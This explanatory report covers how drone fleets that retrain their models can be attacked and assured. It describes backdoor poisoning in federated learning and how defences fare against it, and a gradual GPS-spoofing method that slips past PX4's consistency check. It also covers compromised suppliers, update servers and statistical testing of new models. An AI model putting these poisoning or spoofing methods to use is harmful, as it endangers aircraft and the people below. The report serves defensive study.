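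Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*, compared several of these rules on a task that matters for flight, which is telling genuine satellite signals from false ones. They divided data from one receiver among ten simulated drones, two of them compromised. The attackers trained the detector to accept false signals when one measured feature looked normal, and enlarged their updates three times. Full replacement by a single attacker would have needed a factor of about ten. The table shows how often the detector accepted false signals that carried the trigger:

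| How the server combined updates | Triggered false signals accepted |
|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 63.7% |
| Plain average | 87.8% |
| Average weighted by reported accuracy | 94.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 71.5% |
| Median | 70.1% |
| Krum | 67.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 64.3% |
| Behavioural probing with median | 61.0% |

The first row shows that, even without an attack, this detector accepted nearly two thirds of these signals and caught only 53 per cent of ordinary false ones. The rules limited the damage from the attack but could not correct this underlying weakness. Under the plain average, accuracy on normal data fell by less than two percentage points, which an operator could easily miss.

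Multi-Krum did well because its setting for the number of attackers matched the actual number, two. With four attackers and the same setting, acceptance rose 28 percentage points above the unattacked level. An operator has to choose this setting without knowing how many drones an attacker controls.

Jedrzejczak and colleagues designed behavioural probing, which needs no such setting. The server takes false signals from its own trusted data, changes one feature at a time to a normal-looking value, and gives less weight to drones whose models miss unusually many of the altered signals. The method flagged both attackers in every round and wrongly flagged honest drones 0.3 per cent of the time. But the server probed only eight features, including the one used as the trigger, and set that feature to the trigger's exact value. A server could not prepare such a short list for a camera model, where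 the trigger might be any object in a garden.

### Attackers who imitate honest drones

Rules that look for outliers can fail when a poisoned update resembles the honest ones. *Poisoning Federated Learning with Graph Neural Networks in Internet of Drones* (Li, Noor and colleagues, 2024) described an early attack of this kind on drones. A malicious drone eavesdrops on the models that honest drones transmit. It uses a graph neural network, which learns from the relationships between items, to learn how those models relate to one another and generate a false model that follows a similar structure but makes the shared model worse. The attacker needs no training data.

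Encrypting the transmissions would make this attack harder, since it depends on overhearing the honest models. Jedrzejczak and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see honest updates before the server combines them, so their results do not cover attackers who can. Encryption does not entirely prevent imitation, because every participant receives the shared model, and a compromised drone can train honestly on its own recordings to learn roughly what a normal update looks like.

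All the rules above also depend on honest drones outnumbering the attackers, usually by a set margin. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), which proposes a defence for fleets of cars, acknowledges that its aggregation guarantees nothing once attackers exceed the tolerated share. It recommends monitoring the fleet's detection accuracy separately. Assuming an honest majority is reasonable if an attacker has to capture drones one by one, but much less so if all 1,000 run the same software and a single flaw would let an attacker take over every drone.

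An attacker can also gain a majority by blocking updates from honest drones. Suppose 10 of the 100 drones in a round are compromised, and interference blocks the updates of 81 honest ones. The compromised drones then send 10 of the 19 updates that arrive. The server should therefore cancel a round when too few drones respond. *Improving resilience in federated learning against data poisoning and network disruption*, a master's thesis on drone swarms, reports that its network defences cut training delays during such disruption from 426 to 180 seconds, which would help more honest updates arrive in time.

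### Honest drones in different districts

Drones that serve different parts of a city record different scenes, so their honest updates differ too. For example, a model might have only two parameters, one for recognising roads and one for recognising ponds. Drones over a suburb record many roads and few ponds, so they send the update (1, 0.2). Drones over a lakeside district send (0.2, 1). An attacker who wants the fleet to overlook ponds sends (1, −0.2).

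The cosine is 0.38 between the suburban and lakeside updates and 0.92 between the suburban and attacker's updates. If most drones are suburban and the server rejects any update with a cosine below 0.5, it will remove the honest lakeside drones and keep the attacker. The same problem occurs in real models, although they have far more parameters and no single one corresponds neatly to ponds.

The median can also lose what a minority has learned. If 90 suburban and 10 lakeside drones take part, the average change to the pond parameter is 0.28, while the median is 0.2, the same as if the lakeside drones had not taken part. This is worrying for safety because hazards are often local.

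Cheriguene, Jaafar and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Participation in UAV-Enabled Federated Edge Learning on Non-IID Data*, studied this problem with 50 simulated drones. In one arrangement, each drone held images from only two of the ten classes. They criticise earlier defences that grouped updates by similarity and discarded the small groups, because this would inevitably lose useful data from honest drones. Yet their method also groups updates by cosine similarity and keeps only the largest group. It assumes that attackers control fewer than half the drones, and it could discard updates from an honest district if they formed a separate, smaller group.

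An operator could instead compare each drone only with others from the same district. *When Agentic AI Meets Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme that groups drones so that a compromised one affects only its own group, and keeps a tamper-evident record of the updates. However, small groups are easier to take over. If the invented fleet had 50 districts with 20 drones each, 11 compromised drones in one district would be a majority there but only 1.1 per cent of the fleet.

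Groups can also support a guarantee for the whole fleet. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that learn by trial and error, and gives theoretical evidence that its defence works if the number of malicious agents is less than half the number of groups. With 1,000 drones in 50 groups, the defence would tolerate up to 24 malicious drones, or 2.4 per cent of the fleet.

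### Training without a central server

Drones over a disaster site may have no connection to a server, but they can still train together by exchanging updates with others in radio range. In the method from *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2021), each participant alternates between several steps of training on its own data and several exchanges with its neighbours. Information spreads from neighbour to neighbour, and the local models gradually become more alike.

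Removing the server eliminates a single point of failure but makes poisoning easier in one respect. If a drone gives equal weight to its own update and those of four neighbours, each has a weight of one fifth. An attacker among the neighbours needs to scale up its update by a factor of only five, compared with 100 in the earlier example. No drone sees all the updates either, so each has only a few others to compare with a suspicious one. The drones may also finish with slightly different models, which raises the same approval problem as adaptation on the aircraft.

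*TASER* (Huang and Yang, 2026) presents a defence for this setting that filters updates by frequency instead of searching for outliers. Each drone splits its update into frequencies, as audio software does with a sound. It scores each frequency by its strength and by how consistently it appears across batches of the drone's own training data. The drone then requests only the highest-scoring frequencies from its neighbours and rebuilds an update from what they send. Huang and Yang found that attackers who imitate honest updates tend to concentrate their changes in a narrow middle band of frequencies, and this selection removes most of that band.

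Tests of the TASER defence used handwritten characters (the EMNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The simulation had 200 participants, 40 of them malicious, and picked ten at random in each of 100 rounds. With TASER, the attack success rate stayed below 20 per cent on both datasets. Accuracy fell by about 5 per cent on the photographs and hardly at all on the characters. Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median were largely ineffective against the same attacks, and sometimes did worse than no defence because they classified attackers as honest participants.

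That is a clear improvement, but a success rate just below 20 per cent would still let a trigger work almost one time in five. The results also depend heavily on the share of frequencies that drones keep. When they kept 10 per cent, the attack succeeded about 15 per cent of the time. At 30 per cent, part of the backdoor survived, and at 5 per cent the model lost much of its accuracy. In the design, drones exchange fewer frequencies when the radio link is weak, so poor reception could reduce the share enough to cause that loss of accuracy. Huang and Yang do not describe any tests with moving drones or real radio links, or any attack designed to get round TASER.

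### FedULite and the AERPAW testbed

FedULite, a defence that does use a central server, has better headline figures. Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Robust Training Method for Defending Model Poisoning Attacks*, made both the participants and the server harder to poison. Participants learn partly by matching altered versions of the same image, such as a cropped and a mirrored copy, which makes their models less dependent on a trigger. The server then removes updates that point too far from the average direction. For each parameter, it counts how many of the remaining updates would raise it and how many would lower it, and reverses the change if agreement is too weak.

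The tests used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), EMNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten of 100 participants chosen per round. FedULite reduced the attack success rate from over 90 per cent to below 5 per cent. Accuracy fell by no more than 2 per cent, and training took about 7 per cent longer. FedULite also withstood attackers who knew the server's similarity threshold and kept their updates within it.

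Chen and colleagues varied the share of malicious participants from 10 to 90 per cent. Most rival defences weakened considerably above 40 per cent, but the researchers describe FedULite as remarkably robust throughout. The result at the upper end needs independent confirmation, because if nine in ten participants are malicious, they largely determine the average direction of the updates, and a filter based on that average should favour them. Honest participants' local training may explain some of the resistance, but in a separate test, removing the server's part of the defence made the results significantly worse.

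Two features limit FedULite's usefulness to a delivery fleet. In the main arrangement that Chen and colleagues describe, a drone acts as the server and the participants are devices on the ground, not other aircraft. The server must also see every individual update, which rules out standard secure aggregation, a privacy technique that reveals only the combined result. An operator that chose federated learning to keep images of people's gardens private would have to decide how much of that privacy to give up.

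Kostage, Adepu and colleagues (2025) came closer to drone hardware in *Federated Learning-enabled Network Incident Anomaly Detection Optimization for Drone Swarms*. They used AERPAW, an American research platform with drones, radio masts and computers for testing wireless systems, but emulated the flights. Two to five mobile nodes, one of them malicious, trained a shared model, and a fixed node averaged the results. The model learned to recognise attacks in network traffic from public data from internet-connected devices. The attacker corrupted the malicious node's training data instead of crafting its updates.

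In the paper's summary, adversarial training (training on deliberately altered examples) reaches up to 91.1 per cent accuracy with a third of the data poisoned. In the detailed results, that figure is for all defences combined, and adversarial training alone reaches 85.8 per cent. Accuracy was 93.2 per cent without poisoning or defences. With two thirds of the data poisoned, adversarial training alone reached 81.9 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent for the combined defences. These figures come from one dataset and an attack that added noise to the inputs. This set of results doesn't include a poisoned model without defences, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the defences restored.

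In the detailed results, processor use on active drones peaked at 233 per cent with defences, compared with 207 per cent without an attack or defences. The summary instead describes 233 per cent as the largest increase caused by the defences. The time taken rose more sharply, from 204 to 857 seconds. Kostage and colleagues could not measure the effect on battery life, because the emulation did not connect computing work to battery drain.

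### From test images to flight

None of the experiments on images or network traffic measured what an aircraft would do after its model made a mistake. In the image tests, mistaking a handwritten 4 for a 9 raises the attack success rate. A drone that mistakes a pond for a lawn may land in water, or another sensor may stop the descent. A drone's camera model also handles harder images than the digits and small photographs in these tests.

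Shit and Subudhi (2025), in *Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance*, measured collisions in a simulated city with swarms of 10 to 500 drones. Under attack, the collision rate exceeded 40 per cent with plain federated averaging but stayed at or below 6 per cent with their own system, which uses a trimmed mean.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the trimmed mean, because the system also organises the drones and their decisions differently. The attackers both poisoned updates and reported false positions, so some collisions may have been unrelated to learning. The paper also claims to tolerate attackers making up almost a third of the swarm, yet in one place describes trimming only 20 per cent from each end. If more than 20 per cent of the drones sent extreme values in the same direction, some of those values would remain.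 Even 6 per cent would be unacceptable in a delivery service, because the invented fleet would have 360 collisions a day if that rate applied to each flight.

An older paper, *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (2021), simulated four drones learning together, one of which worked against the others. It measured how far the drones flew along indoor corridors before crashing. Changing how their learning was combined greatly reduced the attacker's effect, but a test of four drones in corridors is weak evidence for how a fleet over a city would perform.

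A server that averages updates without protection is as exposed to an enlarged update when it trains a real fleet's landing model as when it trains a model on digits, and a limit on update size works the same way for both. The attacks' success rates depend on the model, the trigger and how much the participants' data differ, so an operator would have to measure them again with its own aircraft and districts, including the lakeside ones. Zipline and Skydio, which describe uploading flight data to the cloud, would face these attacks only if they moved training onto the aircraft.

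## Compromised aircraft, sensors and software updates

An operator that trains centrally avoids the attacks on averaging, but it still has to trust the drones that record the data and the computers that send out the finished model. An intruder who takes over one drone can usually harm only that drone and what the next model learns from its recordings, while one who breaks into the update service may be able to reach every drone at once.

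### Points of entry

Rout and Kumar describe a drone system as a flight controller, which runs the onboard software and reads the sensors, a ground station, where the operator sets the route, speed and altitude, and a radio link between the two. A fleet that learns from its flights adds cloud accounts, training servers, outside suppliers and an update service. What an attacker gains depends on where they get in:

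| Entry point | Aircraft | Training data | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Drones near the attacker, misled but not controlled | Recordings of those flights | Only through a later model |
| Radio link | One drone, or several on one network | Little, unless logs travel over the link | If all drones share a key |
| Onboard software | One drone | That drone's recordings | If the attacker can exploit the same flaw remotely on the others |
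| Ground station | Every drone it controls | Logs that pass through it | If one station serves the fleet |
| Cloud account | Drones the account can command | Recordings the account can change | If the cloud fails to check the account's permissions |
| Training servers | None directly | All of it | Through the next model version |
| Supplier | Drones with its part or software | Labels or maps it provides | If every drone depends on it |
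| Update service | Drones that accept a false update | None directly | Yes, unless the aircraft reject the update |

In the invented fleet, someone sending false satellite signals beside the altered site would affect 12 flights a day, while a false update installed on all 1,000 drones would affect 6,000.

Someone who steals a drone may be able to reprogram it or extract its secret keys, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026). They could also attach a device that disturbs the sensors without changing the software. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot project, warns that its pre-flight checks cannot catch every kind of tampering. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by the security researcher Nick Aleks about using an infected drone to attack its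 ground station or other drones, which already trust it to some extent. An operator should therefore treat messages from its own aircraft with some suspicion.

Drones may plan their routes with outside data on weather, terrain, obstacles and air traffic, so a supplier that makes no part of the aircraft can still cause trouble. If an attacker changes an obstacle map at its source, every customer's software can plan with the false map. Sharifi and colleagues recommend comparing data from several providers and switching to cautious flight limits when the data cannot be verified.

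### Spoofing a navigator that learned by trial and error

GPS spoofing means sending false satellite signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, which makes them easier to imitate. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) studies whether spoofing could make a drone hit an obstacle that its own sensors had measured correctly.

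The navigator had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn higher rewards. It had no map of the obstacles. Every 0.1 seconds it received the distance and direction of its destination and a depth image, which gives the distance to each visible point. It then chose a speed and a change of heading.

A single neural network steered the drone around obstacles and towards its destination. It processed the depth image through several layers before adding the distance and direction to the destination. Jung and colleagues argue that these late inputs have a relatively large influence on the drone's action. The drone uses its estimated position to calculate the distance and direction. For example, a building might stand 100 metres straight ahead, with the destination 150 metres ahead and 30 metres to the right. If the drone believes it is 30 metres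 further right than it is, the destination seems to be directly behind the building.

The first simulated attacker could feed the navigator any position. It also knew the network's parameters and the depth image, and searched through positions until one produced an action that led to a collision. Jung and colleagues concede that such an attack would be difficult in practice.

Their second attacker knew only the drone's true position and had to get past the checks in the PX4 autopilot. PX4 combines its own prediction with each satellite reading roughly as follows:

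new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction).

K sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading. If K were 0.1 and nothing else changed, one reading a metre off would move the estimate by 10 centimetres, and 30 such readings would move it by about 96 centimetres. PX4 calculates a test ratio from the gap between prediction and reading, and rejects the reading if the ratio exceeds 1. An attacker can therefore shift the false position slightly, wait for the estimate to catch up, and shift it again.

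Jung and colleagues tried this on PX4 in a simulator called Gazebo, waiting 30 readings, or about three seconds, between shifts. After 35 seconds, the estimated position was about 0.00035 degrees from the true one, or 39 metres, and the test ratio had never exceeded 1. That is a little over a metre per second, which they rounded to 0.1 metres every 0.1 seconds. (The paper gives the size of each shift as both 0.00003 and 0.0003 degrees. Only the smaller figure fits this drift.)

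They then tested the navigator in AirSim, a simulator with realistic images, and limited the false movement to that rate. The obstacle was 100 metres from the drone, and the destination was 150 metres ahead, either directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to one side. In the example flights, spoofing caused a collision in both layouts.

The study shows that the attack can work but gives no success rate. Jung and colleagues could not connect the navigator to PX4, so it never flew with PX4's actual estimates. Instead, they measured the drift rate in one simulator and applied it in the other. They also put the false positions directly into the simulated sensor data without transmitting radio signals. A real attacker would have to track the drone by radar or by eye throughout the attack. Even so, good obstacle sensing isn't enough if the same network can give more weight to a false destination.

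### How one spoofed flight can do harm twice

Spoofing can cause harm during flight, when the drone may hit something or descend over the wrong garden. A drone drifting at a metre per second could be over the neighbour's garden after ten seconds of undetected spoofing. It can also cause harm later if the operator keeps the recording for training.

For a reinforcement-learning navigator, a recording contains what the drone sensed, what it did and what reward followed. Jung and colleagues' method stores these recordings in a replay buffer and samples them at random during training. They did not add spoofed flights to the buffer. If an operator did, the training data would pair correct depth images with a false direction to the destination. A crash would then count against the chosen action, even though that action might have been reasonable had the position been correct.

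For a model that classifies the ground, the danger is again that a wrong recorded position gives an image the map label for a different place. The image may still be a good training example if a person labels it without using that position.

An attack that fails in the air can still corrupt the training data. A supervisor might notice the drone drifting and bring it back safely, but the intervention would make the flight look unusual and so more likely to be selected for training. Any resulting error in the next model would affect aircraft that never flew near the attacker.

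Spoofing is easier to detect after a flight than during it. The drone has only a fraction of a second to decide whether to accept each reading, but software on the ground can compare the whole route with camera images, inertial measurements and a stored map before training begins. The software should set aside any flight whose positions do not match these sources, even if the test ratio stayed within its limit.

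### Protecting aircraft and radio links

**Secure boot** checks the software each time a drone starts. A small program, stored in memory that an attacker cannot rewrite, checks the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it. If these checks leave out the model file, a drone could start with genuine software and then load an altered model. Secure boot also doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in genuine software once it is running.

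Each drone also needs its own identity, usually based on a secret key in a protected chip, so that the drone and the ground station can verify each other's identity. If all 1,000 drones shared one key, a thief who extracted it from one could impersonate any of them. With separate keys, the operator can block the stolen drone without blocking the others. Sharifi and colleagues also describe a method that derives each drone's identity from tiny differences between chips, which are very hard to copy.

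The cloud service has to check permission for each action separately, even after it has verified who is making the request. A technician may need to read one drone's battery log, but permission to do that should not allow them to steer the drone or change the training labels.

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading radio messages, and authentication lets the drone check who sent a command. MAVLink, a common protocol for communication between drones and ground stations, does not encrypt messages. Its second version lets operators sign each message, which authenticates the sender but leaves the content readable. Sharifi and colleagues report that few operators use this option, partly because of hardware and performance limits. Encryption also takes computing time and battery power, both scarce on a small drone.

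An attacker can still jam the link by drowning it out with noise. The drone may then hover, return home or make a forced landing, depending on its settings.

### What a signed update proves

A signature on an update lets an aircraft check where the update came from, even if the file passed through computers that the operator doesn't trust. The operator first computes the hash of the model file M, written H(M), and signs it with a private key:

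s = Sign(private key, H(M)).

Each aircraft carries the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. It computes the hash of the file it received and installs the model only if

Verify(public key, H(M), s) = true.

Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so the check fails. An intruder on the update server cannot sign the new hash without the private key, but may be able to sign anything if the operator keeps that key on the same server.

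Operators separate their signing keys. One key can sign flight control software and another can sign models, so that a thief with the model key cannot replace the flight control software. Operators can keep the key that authorises the others on a computer with no network connection, and can require two people to be present to use it.

A valid signature does not show that a model is current, so an attacker could resend an old, correctly signed version that has a known fault. Aircraft can refuse any version older than the one they carry, provided the operator has a separate way to authorise a rollback.

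Signing a file also offers protection separate from a website's certificate. The certificate helps a computer confirm that it has connected to the right internet address and lets it encrypt the connection. An attacker who takes control of the address may be able to obtain a genuine certificate for it, and Sharifi and colleagues warn that many drone systems trust any encrypted web connection. However, controlling the address does not give the attacker the private key needed to sign the file.

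The signature proves that the holder of the key released this exact file, but not that the model is safe. Suppose the ten recordings of the altered site cause the invented fleet's next model to classify a pond as lawn, the tests miss the error, and the operator signs the model. All 1,000 aircraft accept it because the signature is genuine and the file is unchanged, and they may then try to leave parcels in the pond.

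If each drone signs its recordings, the operator can tell which aircraft made them and detect later changes. But a drone that accepts a false satellite position will sign that false position. In federated learning, a compromised drone that still has its key can put a valid signature on a poisoned update.

### Flaws that researchers and users found

The clearest recent example of access to thousands of machines involves robot vacuums made by DJI, a company better known for its drones. Sims reports in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* that Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his vacuum with a games controller. In early 2026 he used an AI coding tool to write an app and connected it to DJI's cloud, which gave him access to about 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries. Several thousand portable power stations used the same system, which brought the total above 10,000.

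Azdoufal could steer the vacuums, look through their cameras and view floor plans of strangers' homes, all without breaking into DJI's servers. DJI attributed the problem to a fault in how its cloud checked permissions, and said it had already been working on a fix that had not yet reached every device. It also said that very few people had exploited the fault, nearly all of them security researchers. The same fault in a drone operator's cloud could expose a whole fleet, even if every aircraft had its own key and an encrypted link.

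A flaw found in many drone models may still give an attacker only limited control. Mondo's *Otkriven ozbiljan propust na DJI dronovima* describes a Bluetooth flaw in 16 DJI drone models that attackers could exploit without a password. In controlled tests, researchers changed settings, deleted stored data and switched drones off. They could also cut a drone's connection to its pilot, but they did not show that they could steer it. The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, so the flaw offered no obvious way to attack thousands of drones at once. Mondo reports no evidence of real attacks and recommends installing DJI's latest firmware, which protects against the flaw.

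The news site DroneDJ reports a more general flaw in PX4, found by the security company CYVIATION. PX4's default settings might not verify who sent a command, so an attacker on the same network could take over a drone. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory. According to BeyondMachines, researchers confirmed the flaw in a version whose name includes "SITL" (software in the loop), a term for running the autopilot in simulation. PX4's developers recommend signing messages on every link except a physical USB connection. The number of drones at risk depends on how many operate without message signing on a network that an attacker can reach.

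### Attacks on operating systems and suppliers

Attackers have reached drone suppliers, though public reports do not show that any attacker altered a learned model. On 24 July 2026, someone took control of the domain name (DNS) settings of CubePilot, an Australian maker of flight controllers. SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026) reports that the attacker could redirect visitors and obtained certificates for the company's entire web domain. Visitors to the customer portal or forum that day may have given their passwords to the attacker.

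CubePilot regained control the same day and had the certificates revoked. It told customers not to install firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July until the company had checked the files. Hollingworth's *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems taken offline after ‘security incident’* reports that chief executive Philip Rowse confirmed the company had taken its business portal offline. At the time of SC Media's report, CubePilot did not yet know whether anyone had altered the firmware. Its controllers are used in search and rescue, surveying, agriculture and defence, so altered firmware could have reached the aircraft of many unrelated operators.

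For almost 33 hours in late August 2026, an attacker diverted internet traffic intended for the makers of Virtualizor, a program for managing web hosting. The attacker also obtained a certificate and delivered malicious updates, Cimpanu (2026) reports in *BGP hijack targets Virtualizor to deliver malicious updates*. A drone that trusted any file from the right address would be vulnerable to the same method.

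The closest drone case became public in November 2026, after Quantum Systems, a German manufacturer, detected an intrusion in late October. Antena 3's *Startup-ul de 7 miliarde de euro care produce drone pentru Ucraina*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company told customers its update server had distributed a malicious file for QBase. Operators use QBase on the ground to plan and control missions, including those of the Vector reconnaissance drone.

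The file reached servers of the German armed forces (the Bundeswehr) and other customers. According to TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones*, it could have allowed infected installations to receive unauthorised instructions, but it did not reach the aircraft. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю*, adds that nobody has disclosed how many customers installed the file or whether the attackers kept access to customers' systems. Even if the aircraft are clean, an attacker might use infected ground software to change a mission or read the reconnaissance data.

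The Bundeswehr grounded its Quantum drones as a precaution. CNA's *Quantum Systems says grounded German military drones flying again after cyberattack* reports, citing a company statement, that they were flying again by 13 November. Quantum said that no other customer had grounded its aircraft and that operating them posed no risk. The company's public statement of 12 November did not include technical details of the malware, so it is unclear whether the false update carried a valid signature.

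Russia's jamming of satellite signals in Ukraine is confirmed state action, whereas nobody has publicly identified the attackers in the CubePilot or Quantum cases. Wirtualna Polska's *Ukraińskie drony nagle zaczęły spadać na ziemię. Niemcy rozwiązali zagadkę* reports that Quantum drones began falling while returning from missions in late 2022, after months without trouble. The company's engineers traced the crashes to jamming and added AI-based software to help fly the aircraft, along with a manual landing control. Jamming can affect many drones in an area without giving the attacker access to any of them.

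The false QBase update stood out because it was unscheduled, according to Der Spiegel's account in Rzeczpospolita's *Producent dronów dla armii Niemiec i Ukrainy zaatakowany. Flota dronów uziemiona*. A false update timed to match a planned release would be harder to notice. In a fleet that expects a new model every six weeks, staff would therefore need to check the file against a hash that the release team had sent separately.

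## Testing and approving a retrained model

A matching hash confirms only that staff have the file the release team approved. The team's decision to approve it depends on learning assurance, which is planned evidence that the data, training and testing of a model meet stated safety requirements. Engineers can trace each part of conventional aviation software to the requirement it serves. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing guidelines for machine learning in aviation, and their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) notes that engineers cannot trace a learned model this way directly, because training produces its detailed design. The evidence has to come from the data and the tests instead.

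### Requirements, operating conditions and data

Safety requirements are set first for the whole aircraft, such as "the drone must not release a parcel over water". Meeting a target for one component, such as "the model must classify 99 per cent of pond pictures correctly", may not satisfy that requirement. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a strong test score for a model doesn't establish that the whole machine behaves correctly or fails safely.

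Suppose a drone takes ten pictures as it descends and releases the parcel only if the model classifies all ten as lawn. If the model mistakes 1 per cent of pond pictures for lawn, and each error is independent of the others, the chance of ten errors is 0.01¹⁰, which is negligible. But the errors may all come from the one pond in 100 that is covered in duckweed, which the model always mistakes for lawn. The model still classifies 99 per cent of pond pictures correctly, but the drone will drop a parcel into one pond in 100.

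Zheng and colleagues recommend writing a contract for each learned component. The contract lists the assumed operating conditions, such as sensor quality, weather and the longest acceptable delay, and the properties the component's output should have when those conditions are met. If an assumption fails, for example because the lens has fogged up, the component should report "unknown" so that the aircraft's other systems don't treat an unreliable result as correct.

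Together, the assumptions define the aircraft's operating conditions, perhaps daylight, light wind, no snow and a list of districts. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (European Union Aviation Safety Agency [EASA], 2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants where these limits lie and what the system should not be used for. Test results support a model only within the limits, so an operator that adds a hillier district needs new evidence even if it hasn't changed the model's parameters.

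Engineers then check whether the data covers those conditions. Eight kinds of ground, four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and four seasons make 640 combinations. If each of the 252 new recordings in a release shows one combination, they can cover at most 252 of the 640. Recordings from earlier releases will fill some of the gaps, and engineers can cross out combinations that never occur. Unlike a count of recordings, a grid of the combinations at least shows engineers which ones are missing from the training data.

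EASA also proposes a rule for software tools, which could apply to a model that labels training data. An aviation organisation may not need to qualify a tool if someone fully and independently checks its output. Without such a check, an organisation that relies on the output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. An operator whose staff review only the uncertain labels is relying on the confident ones without checking them, including the 30 ponds labelled as lawn.

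The trusted test set becomes less reliable the more engineers use it to choose and adjust models. If they train 20 candidates and keep the one with the best score, part of that model's lead will be luck. Each round of adjustments also fits the models a little more closely to those particular recordings. A common remedy is to keep a second test set hidden from the training team and use it only on the final candidate.

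### Replay, simulation and test flights

Replay means feeding the sensor data from old flights to the new version and comparing its decisions with those of the version that flew. Engineers can include every near miss in the archive, so that retraining does not undo earlier corrections. They should also run the same recording more than once, because Butler and colleagues warn that deep learning models may give different outputs for identical inputs.

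A recording cannot show what would have happened after a different decision. If the old model descended towards a lawn but the new one would have moved three metres to the left, the recording has no footage from that position. Running the new model on working drones while the old one stays in control gives fresher data but has the same limitation.

Simulation fills that gap, because the simulated scene changes as the drone moves. It also lets engineers test events that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a child running under a descending parcel. The results depend on how well the simulated world matches the real one. If its designers never thought of duckweed, no number of simulated deliveries will reveal the error. Zipline's faulty control software passed tens of thousands of simulated flights. Butler and colleagues note that methods for coordinating fleets may work in simulation but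 produce oscillations or deadlocks among real aircraft. They want simulations that mix synthetic and real data, and estimate two to four years for that work.

Test flights use the real aircraft, including its computer. Engineers usually train a model in a data centre and then convert it to run on a small chip, and this conversion can change its answers slightly. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a chip design for running learned models, lists expected certification requirements, including proof that such a conversion preserves a model's meaning. The release team therefore has to repeat its tests on the converted file, which is also the file whose hash it signs.

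### What a run of safe flights proves

Test flights and early deliveries produce a count of flights and a count of failures. The team has to define a failure beforehand, for instance as any attempt to release a parcel over water, a road or a person. Suppose a version completes n flights without one. If its true failure rate is p and the flights are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

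(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. In the invented fleet each drone makes six flights a day, which gives these bounds:

| Drones flying the new version | Time without a failure | Flights | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 50 | 10 days | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 42 days | 252,000 | 1 in 84,000 |
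| 1,000 | 50 days | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

If the whole fleet flies the model, a bound of 1 in 1,000 would still allow six failures a day. A bound of 1 in 100,000 would allow about one every 17 days. Demonstrating that lower bound takes 50 days of fleet flights, but the operator replaces the model after 42, so no version stays in service long enough to demonstrate it through its own flights.

One failure during the trial raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so 50 drones would need almost 16 days to reach 1 in 1,000. The team should decide before the trial whether to allow this extension. If it stops after ten days without a failure but extends the trial whenever one failure occurs, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will pass about 8 per cent of the time instead of 5.

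Testing more versions makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If a version that fails once in 1,000 flights has a 5 per cent chance of a clean ten-day trial, and the team tries ten different versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one has a clean trial is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. The assurance records should therefore include the versions that failed the trial.

The flights also have to be independent, and deliveries often are not. Suppose the 3,000 flights go to only 300 gardens and the model always gives the same answer in the same garden. The trial then contains 300 independent results, and the bound is 1 in 100. Similarly, flights made over ten sunny days in June provide little evidence of how the model will perform in November, however many there are.

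An overall failure rate can also hide a rare hazard. If one flight in 100 passes over a pond on its final descent, a test of 3,000 flights will include about 30 that do. No failures in those 30 would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent over ponds. If only three of the 30 pass over ponds with duckweed, the failure rate over duckweed could be as high as 63 per cent.

A trial in which a backdoor's trigger never appears gives no evidence about how often the drone fails when the trigger is present. If p is that failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in n flights past the trigger is (1 − p)ⁿ. With no such flights, n is 0 and the chance is 1 whatever p is, so the failure rate could be 100 per cent even after 300,000 flights without the trigger. The trial's bound on the overall failure rate applies only to the conditions during the trial, and an attacker can change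 them by waiting until the whole fleet has the new version before putting out the trigger. Testing likely triggers gives evidence about those triggers only.

### Releasing to part of the fleet

In a staged release, only a few aircraft receive the retrained model at first, because early flights may reveal faults that every earlier test missed. For example, if the new version fails once in 100 flights and each drone flies six times a day, a first release to 50 drones would produce about three failures on the first day, compared with about 60 if all 1,000 drones carried it. There is about a 5 per cent chance that the 50 drones would have no failures that day and the fault would go unnoticed.

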